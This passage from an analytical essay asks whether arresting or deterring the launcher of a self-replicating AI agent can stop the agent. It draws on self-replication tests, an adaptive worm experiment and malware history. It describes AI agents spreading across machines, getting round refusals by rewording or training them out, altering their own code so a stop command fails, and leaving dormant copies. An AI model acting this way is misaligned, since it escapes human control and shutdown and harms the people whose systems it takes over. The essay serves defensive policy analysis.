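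|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |

Deterring 90% of launchers would prevent about 90% of the threats, scams and spam if all the agents were equally harmful. It would do much less to prevent a disaster that a single agent could cause, since there would still be a 63% chance that at least one agent would spread. Even this is optimistic, because the people who ignored the threat of punishment would probably be more skilled and more malicious than those who gave up.

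Threatening punishment is a reasonable policy for ordinary harms, but a poor main defence against an agent that nobody can stop. The threat may also discourage careful people with useful projects more than it discourages dangerous people.

### After the launch

The threat of punishment can prevent a release only if it influences the launcher beforehand. Once the agent is running, the threat can still help if the launcher is able to stop the agent, because shutting it down early limits both the harm and the eventual punishment. A launcher who can't stop the agent can only stay silent or come forward.

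Coming forward turns a possible punishment into a nearly certain one. Suppose Dana launched an agent and has a 10% chance of a penalty that would be as bad for her as losing $200,000. Her expected loss from staying silent is $20,000. If she were purely self-interested, she would confess only if the penalty for doing so were equivalent to less than $20,000, a discount of more than 90%. In general, if the chance of punishment without a confession is p, the discount must exceed 1 − p. It must therefore exceed 70% when that chance is 30%, and 99% when it is 1%.

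Dana may have other reasons to confess. If the agent keeps finding new victims, her penalty may grow the longer she stays silent. She may also feel guilty, or want to tell her side of the story before someone else does. She can give investigators the agent's instructions and passwords, and tell them which wallets it started with and which servers it rented first. Most of this information loses value as the agent moves and copies itself, so investigators want it early, when Dana has the least reason to think they will find her.

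Courts already reward cooperation in computer crime cases, but mostly when it comes after an arrest. Collier and colleagues describe an American who helped run the booter LizardStresser and received three months in prison after pleading guilty and cooperating. The three men sentenced in September 2018 for writing and using Mirai each got five years of probation and 2,500 hours of community service instead of prison, because they had helped investigators identify other suspects and helped companies respond to attacks.

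Mirai also shows how fear of arrest can lead to more harm. In September 2016, its author published the source code, apparently to have an excuse for possessing a copy. Three weeks later, somebody used a network of devices infected with Mirai to attack the internet company Dyn, which disrupted Twitter, PayPal and Netflix. A frightened launcher could likewise publish an agent's code so that anyone could plausibly have launched it, or delete the only passwords that could be used to stop it.

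A formal leniency scheme could offer a better way out. There is a precedent in competition law, where the US Justice Department lets the first company to report a price-fixing cartel avoid prosecution if it cooperates. This gives each member a reason to confess before the others do. A lone launcher has no accomplices who might confess first, so a scheme for agents would need a deadline. It might reduce penalties most for people who report within a day of losing control, and not at all once investigators have contacted them.

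Leniency can also encourage the releases it is meant to clean up. Suppose Dana's chance of punishment is 30%, which would normally deter her, but she knows that she can confess for a penalty worth $15,000. Her agent would earn $20,000, so she launches it and plans to confess. If she also has to give up the $20,000, confessing costs her $35,000. That is more than she stands to gain from launching, so she refrains, and less than the $60,000 that silence would cost if she launched anyway. A scheme that preserves deterrence needs to set the full cost of confessing, R, so that

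G < R < p × F.

If the chance of punishment is only 1%, no such R exists, because p × F is $2,000 and Dana would launch anyway. Near-total leniency then weakens deterrence little further, and it may be the only way to get her information.

Prosecutors can't promise that victims won't sue, and the threat of a lawsuit might keep a launcher silent even after an offer of immunity. Anonymous reporting would avoid that problem. Shambaugh told MJ Rathbun's launcher that they could stay anonymous, and they came forward, although nobody knows how much the offer influenced them. An anonymous launcher could also send a host or a model provider the details it needs to cut an agent off. But the launcher would escape punishment, and the victims would still have nobody to sue.

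## What catching the launcher does to copies already running

Suppose the police arrest Dana, or she confesses. Her agent keeps running, because an arrest doesn't affect the computer it runs on. What happens next depends on how much the agent and its copies still need from her.

### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues divide agents into four levels according to how much they can do without a sponsor.

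At level 1, the sponsor supplies the accounts, the computer and the money. The agent that Dana told to fix bugs for a fee started at this level. If she gives the police her passwords, they can stop it the same day. If she refuses, they can go to the host and the model provider, and the agent will stop anyway when her prepaid credit runs out.

At level 2, the agent holds its own money and earns enough to cover its costs, so Dana's arrest no longer cuts off its funding. But it still runs on one machine, and closing the hosting account shuts it down. Dana can do that if she opened the account. If the agent rented the server itself with cryptocurrency, she may not have the password, and the police will need the host's help.

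At level 3, the agent doesn't depend on any particular machine. It can rent a new one, transfer its keys, instructions and memory, and carry on. Dana can switch off the copies she knows about, but she may not know about most copies.

At level 4, the copies also adapt by trying new strategies and code, testing the changes, and undoing the ones that make things worse. Dana's knowledge of the agent therefore goes out of date. Qu and colleagues call this stage "launch-and-detach", because the agent no longer needs its launcher or any single company.

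| Level | What the agent can do | What the launcher can still switch off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools on a sponsor's accounts | Everything |
| 2 | Pay its own costs on one machine | The machine, if the launcher controls the hosting account |
| 3 | Start copies on other machines | Known copies, and any wallet the copies share |
| 4 | Change its own methods and code | Perhaps nothing |

Even at level 4, Dana could probably tell investigators what the copies are trying to achieve, because the agents that Qu and colleagues analyse change their methods but keep the goal their launcher set.

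The levels assume that an agent buys its computing. An agent that runs on hacked computers pays no rent, so it can spread without earning money.

### Can agents earn their costs?

Few agents have a documented income. Besides the blogging agent that made about $200 in a week, Qu and colleagues mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, where agents compete and reproduce in a shared environment. Most agents of this kind rely on a single source of income, usually the sale of "meme coins" (tokens whose price depends on online popularity), so a platform can cut off their income by changing its rules.

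It is also hard to measure whether an agent makes a profit. Qu and colleagues found no comprehensive benchmark that counts both what an agent earns and what it spends. They think long jobs are especially difficult because an agent works from its own earlier output, so a small mistake at the start can spoil everything that follows. An agent that rewrites itself can also break something that used to work.

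They reply that an agent doesn't have to make money at everything, or all the time. A few good weeks in a narrow market could pay for several copies. But an agent with small profits would copy itself slowly. The blogging agent would have had about $32 a week left after running costs, so it would have needed about 22 days to save $100 for a new copy. The two copies would then compete for the same readers.

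### Copying tests at Palisade Research

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found in a December 2025 report that leading models were good at dealing with companies that rent out computers but struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and keep access to them. Tests in 2026 show that models have become much better at copying themselves.

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether a model could break into a server, install a model there and start it. Its paper on the tests, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), counts a run as successful if the new copy answered a request. This table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

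| Model | What it copied | Runs | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | A Qwen model | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | A Qwen model | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | A Qwen model | 36 | 33% |

Claude and GPT run on their makers' computers and can't access their own model files, so they had to copy another developer's model. If someone used Claude to spread copies of Qwen, banning that person's account would stop Claude from making more, but the existing copies would keep running.

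Refusals would slow down some launchers. The larger Qwen model refused 77 of 124 times, so it succeeded in only 7% of all runs. But a launcher can reword the request, and anyone with an open-weight model's files can train the refusals out of it.

The copies could also make copies. Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada and left it alone. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes, it had copied itself to the United States, from there to Finland, and from there to India. The researchers then stopped the test. An investigator trying to shut down such a chain would have to deal with machines in four countries, although the person who launched it might have stayed in one country throughout.

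However, the targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where real applications rarely keep them. The prompt also named the machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and have suitable chips.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who wasn't involved in the research, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he added that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous. This objection is strong for an ordinary office network but weaker for a data centre that moves large models every day. In some runs, the agent also avoided the transfer by downloading the model from Hugging Face.

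Some agents could spread without copying a model. The essay *personality self replicators* points out that agents like those on OpenClaw, the framework MJ Rathbun ran on, consist of a few text files and use a model hosted elsewhere. They would therefore depend more on outside resources that somebody could cut off.

### The Toronto worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop them by repairing a few flaws. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm from a team led by the University of Toronto that uses an open-weight model to plan a separate attack on each machine.

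The team released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and let it run for seven days without help. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chain had seven generations. Just over half of its individual attacks failed, but other copies tried the same machines again.

The worm ran its model on the machines it captured, and copies on weaker devices used the model on those machines, so it needed no provider account, rented server or income. Guan and colleagues conclude that no single point of control can stop it, because surviving copies take over the work and can recapture machines that defenders have cleaned. If Dana had released it, her arrest would give the police one of about 20 machines.

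The test conditions favored the worm because every machine had at least one flaw, none had antivirus software, and each could reach all the others. In the main runs, the model ran on a shared pool of chips, so the worm may have spread faster than it would have on captured hardware. The team separately tested whether the worm could set up its own model on such hardware, and it succeeded in about 69% of 32 attempts.

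The worm also made no attempt to hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the experiment as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can go unnoticed. According to the same paper, defenders could still block its spread by isolating machines, replacing stolen passwords, fixing flaws and dividing networks into separate parts. Defenders can do all of this without knowing who released the worm.

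### Cheap devices, and what has happened outside the laboratory

Most computers can't run a capable model, which limits where such a worm can run. In October 2026, Anthropic tested whether agents could instead spread across cheap household devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes a test on eight simulated Android devices with a deliberately unprotected connection. GLM-5.2, a very large open-weight model, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

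GLM-5.2 was far too big for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each one. Switching off that server would have ended the spread, because no smaller open-weight model completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. Small models could set themselves up on real hardware, but very slowly. Anthropic estimated that one model would need 28 to 51 hours on cheap TV boxes, and another model would need 71 to 150 hours.

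The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports Anthropic's forecast that small models could manage the whole process by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Models with that ability would still run on slow hardware. According to Tom's Hardware, two million infected devices would provide only about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 chips.

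No public evidence shows an AI agent sustaining itself and spreading from machine to machine outside a test. In May, O'Reilly knew of no such case that used a locally run model. In October, Anthropic's researchers wrote, "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator", according to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*. Guan and colleagues say their worm has never run outside its contained network.

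Parts of the process have happened in the real world. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet during tests and broke into the systems of three organisations. The attack agent that Symantec caught in its decoy was built to use other people's models. A copying agent would combine abilities like these. Its victims might not realise at first that it was an AI, as happened at RubyGems.

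Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes experts who worry more about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about agents spreading on their own. If the experts are right, the first agents that copy themselves will probably have launchers who want something from them and stay in contact with them.

### A simple model of growth

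Arithmetic shows how much an arrest can achieve once copies can start more copies. Suppose each copy starts *s* new copies a day on average, and defenders remove copies at a rate of *r* a day. If N copies are running, the number changes at the rate

dN/dt = sN − rN = (s − r)N,

so after *t* days, a starting number N₀ has become

N(t) = N₀ × e^((s−r)t).

The rates in this table are invented to illustrate the formula. Each row starts with 1,000 copies.

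| Event | *s* | *r* | What happens to the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 0.5 | 0.3 | They double about every 3.5 days |
| An arrest disables 90% of them | 0.5 | 0.3 | The other 100 grow back to 1,000 in about 11.5 days |
| Defenders remove copies twice as fast | 0.5 | 0.6 | They halve about every 7 days |
| An arrest prevents any new copies | 0 | 0.3 | They halve about every 2.3 days |

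An arrest that disables 90% of the copies sets the rest back by less than two weeks, because they still multiply and are removed at the same rates as before. If copies are removed faster than they multiply, they eventually die out even without an arrest. An arrest is most effective when the copies need something from the launcher to multiply, such as a server that installs each new one. Taking that away reduces the rate at which they multiply, *s*, to zero, and ordinary clean-up can then remove the remaining copies.

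An arrest in the first days could end an outbreak that the same arrest would only interrupt a month later, because when only a few copies remain, they may all disappear by chance before their numbers recover. If copies start and disappear at random and independently, the chance that *n* of them all die out is (r/s)ⁿ. At the rates in the table's first row, that is 22% for three copies but less than 1% for ten.

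The formula leaves out the finite supply of machines. Suppose only 1,000 machines suit the agent, and each copy spreads more slowly as they fill up. With *s* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.3, the number of copies levels off at 400. If an arrest removed 90% of them, the remaining 40 would take about 22 days to grow back to 360. Repairing the machines as well as cleaning them would lower the number at which the copies level off.

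The Toronto worm didn't follow the formula either. Its numbers grew roughly linearly at first, then more slowly as it ran short of easy targets. It took about five days to reach half the network. Real copies may also get in each other's way, wait before they act, or change their behaviour when defenders respond. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that an AI system might leave dormant copies on many devices, which could restart once authorities relaxed their emergency measures.

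Palisade's public simulator, which sets no limit on targets, produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours using the speed and success rate that Claude Opus achieved in the tests, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. Starting from one copy, the number of copies would double about every 53 minutes and recover from a 90% loss in under three hours. Palisade calls this an upper limit because real machines are harder to find and break into.

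Past clean-ups give a rough idea of *r*. Anthropic's researchers cite figures for Mirai, malware that infected cameras, home routers and similar devices. When internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers. Assuming a constant rate, *r* was about 0.18 a day with quarantine and 0.10 a day without notification.

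For the worm to keep growing despite the faster clean-up, each copy would have to start another within about five and a half days. The quicker of Anthropic's two small models could do that if setup were the only delay. The other might not, since its estimated setup time ranges from three days to more than six. Both would also need time to find a device and break into it, so whether even a slow worm keeps growing could be a close call, and could depend on whether a provider quarantines its customers.

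### Four pieces of malware that outran their authors

Malicious software has been copying itself for decades, and in some cases the police caught the author or the author abandoned the program. None of these programs used an AI model.

**The Morris worm.** On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that spread much faster than he had intended. It reached an estimated 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, which could have helped in the first few hours, but the worm had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late. Programmers at several universities took the worm apart and published repairs within a couple of days. A newspaper named Morris that week, and a court later gave him three years' probation, but neither helped stop the worm.

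At its peak in late 2016, Mirai controlled about 600,000 devices. Infected devices searched for new victims by themselves, but a server run by the operators installed the program on each one, so seizing that server could have stopped the original network from growing. By the time Mirai's three creators pleaded guilty in December 2017, however, other criminals had used the published code to build their own versions with their own servers. Criminals were still adapting the code years later.

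Emotet infected computers through email, and its operators sold other criminals access to them. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized its control servers and could then send orders to the infected machines. German police used this access to send out an update that removed Emotet on 25 April. The update worked very well because every copy still took orders from the seized servers. Ukrainian police identified two people who had allegedly maintained the servers, but others remained free, and Emotet came back in November 2021 with the help of computers that another criminal network had already infected.

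Hackers linked to the Chinese state made a version of the spying tool PlugX that spread through USB drives. They later appear to have abandoned it, but it kept spreading. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia paid $7 to take over the one internet address that the copies contacted for commands. Between 90,000 and 100,000 network addresses were still contacting it every day. Whoever controlled that address could send PlugX's built-in command to delete itself. French authorities began a clean-up in July 2024, and by January 2025 the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,200 American computers. These removals did not require an arrest. Copies on offline computers or unplugged USB drives could survive and spread again.

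In the two clean-ups that removed running copies on command, the authorities or a security company controlled a channel the copies still took commands from. Neither clean-up needed help from the operators, who were fugitives in Emotet's case and had abandoned PlugX. The Morris worm's author was the most willing to help, but he had no way to reach the copies.

### What a captured launcher can supply

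A launcher may have several things that investigators can use, and police can sometimes find them on a seized computer without the launcher's help.

| What the launcher has | What defenders can do with it | When it can end the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords for servers and model accounts | Shut down what the launcher rented | The copies run nowhere else |
| The key to a shared wallet | Take the money the copies live on | The copies pay for computing and have no other funds |
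| A control key or stop command | Order every copy to delete itself | The copies still listen and obey |
| The code and first instructions | Recognise copies and repair the flaws they exploit | Rarely by itself, but it speeds up removal |
| The first machines and the names of any helpers | Find later copies and prevent a new release | Only a few copies exist |

The stop command is the most valuable of these, since defenders could use it without finding any of the machines the agent runs on. A careful launcher might build one in and protect it with a secret key so that rivals couldn't use it. Investigators would then need the key, and a launcher who had lost it couldn't help them use the command. A launcher who wanted nobody to be able to stop the agent would leave the command out.

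An AI agent might also remove the command. Guan and colleagues saw their worm change its own code several times after an attack or copying attempt failed. As far as they report, it wasn't trying to escape their controls, but they decided they couldn't trust any safeguard inside the agent's own machine and put their containment outside its reach. A stop command has the same weakness. After several generations of changes, some copies might no longer recognise it, and those copies would survive and multiply.

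The code is useful for longer, even though an adaptive worm has no fixed list of attacks to block. The Toronto worm left consistent traces on the network, and someone who had read its code would know where to look for them. Finding those traces increases *r* in the growth model. If defenders could already remove copies at a rate of 0.3 a day, the code would have to help them exceed 0.5 a day before the number of copies fell.

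Passwords lose value fastest. They might work on every machine the agent uses on the first day, but a few weeks later they might work only on the server Dana rented, which the copies may have stopped using.

### Does the launcher still matter?

One view is that the launcher of a self-copying agent soon becomes irrelevant. The Toronto worm needs no provider, money or central server, so a cooperative launcher would have almost nothing to hand over. Air and colleagues argue that once an agent spreads beyond the machines it started on, there is no single off switch and nobody owns the growing population of copies. The malware cases fit this view quite well. PlugX kept running after its operators had left, and Mirai's code remained in use after its authors were convicted.

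People who hold this view can also point out that the technical obstacles are falling quickly. Claude's success rate in Palisade's tests rose from 6% to 81% between models released nine months apart, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. The smallest Qwen model that succeeded ran on a single chip that costs one or two dollars an hour to rent. An agent that adapts could also replace whatever an arrest took away, such as its source of money.

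The opposing view is that most real agents are far less independent than this. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. Released agents depend on someone's model account, server or wallet, and even Conway's Automaton gets nearly everything through one company. The models that copy themselves most reliably are too big for ordinary computers, and the tests that show otherwise took place on networks without defences.

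Launchers also have reasons to keep control. A criminal who wants to avoid attention may not want an agent that attacks everything it can reach. Emotet's operators needed a way to send commands to the infected machines because they were selling access to them. A launcher who wants a share of an agent's earnings has to keep some connection to its copies. These connections give the police something to seize. For agents at level 1 or 2, arresting the right person can stop them the same day.

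This second view describes today's agents better, but it supports arrests less than it seems to. A model provider or host can cut off an agent without knowing who launched it. Arresting the launcher is therefore essential only when the launcher personally controls something the agent needs, such as a home computer or the key to a shared wallet, or holds a secret stop command. The first view is right about agents like the Toronto worm, but nobody has yet reported one in the wild.

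An arrest can also prevent the next release, an effect the growth model doesn't include. Emotet returned within a year because the people who knew how to run it were still free. If Dana were the only person with her agent's code, holding her would at least mean that defenders had to clear the network only once.
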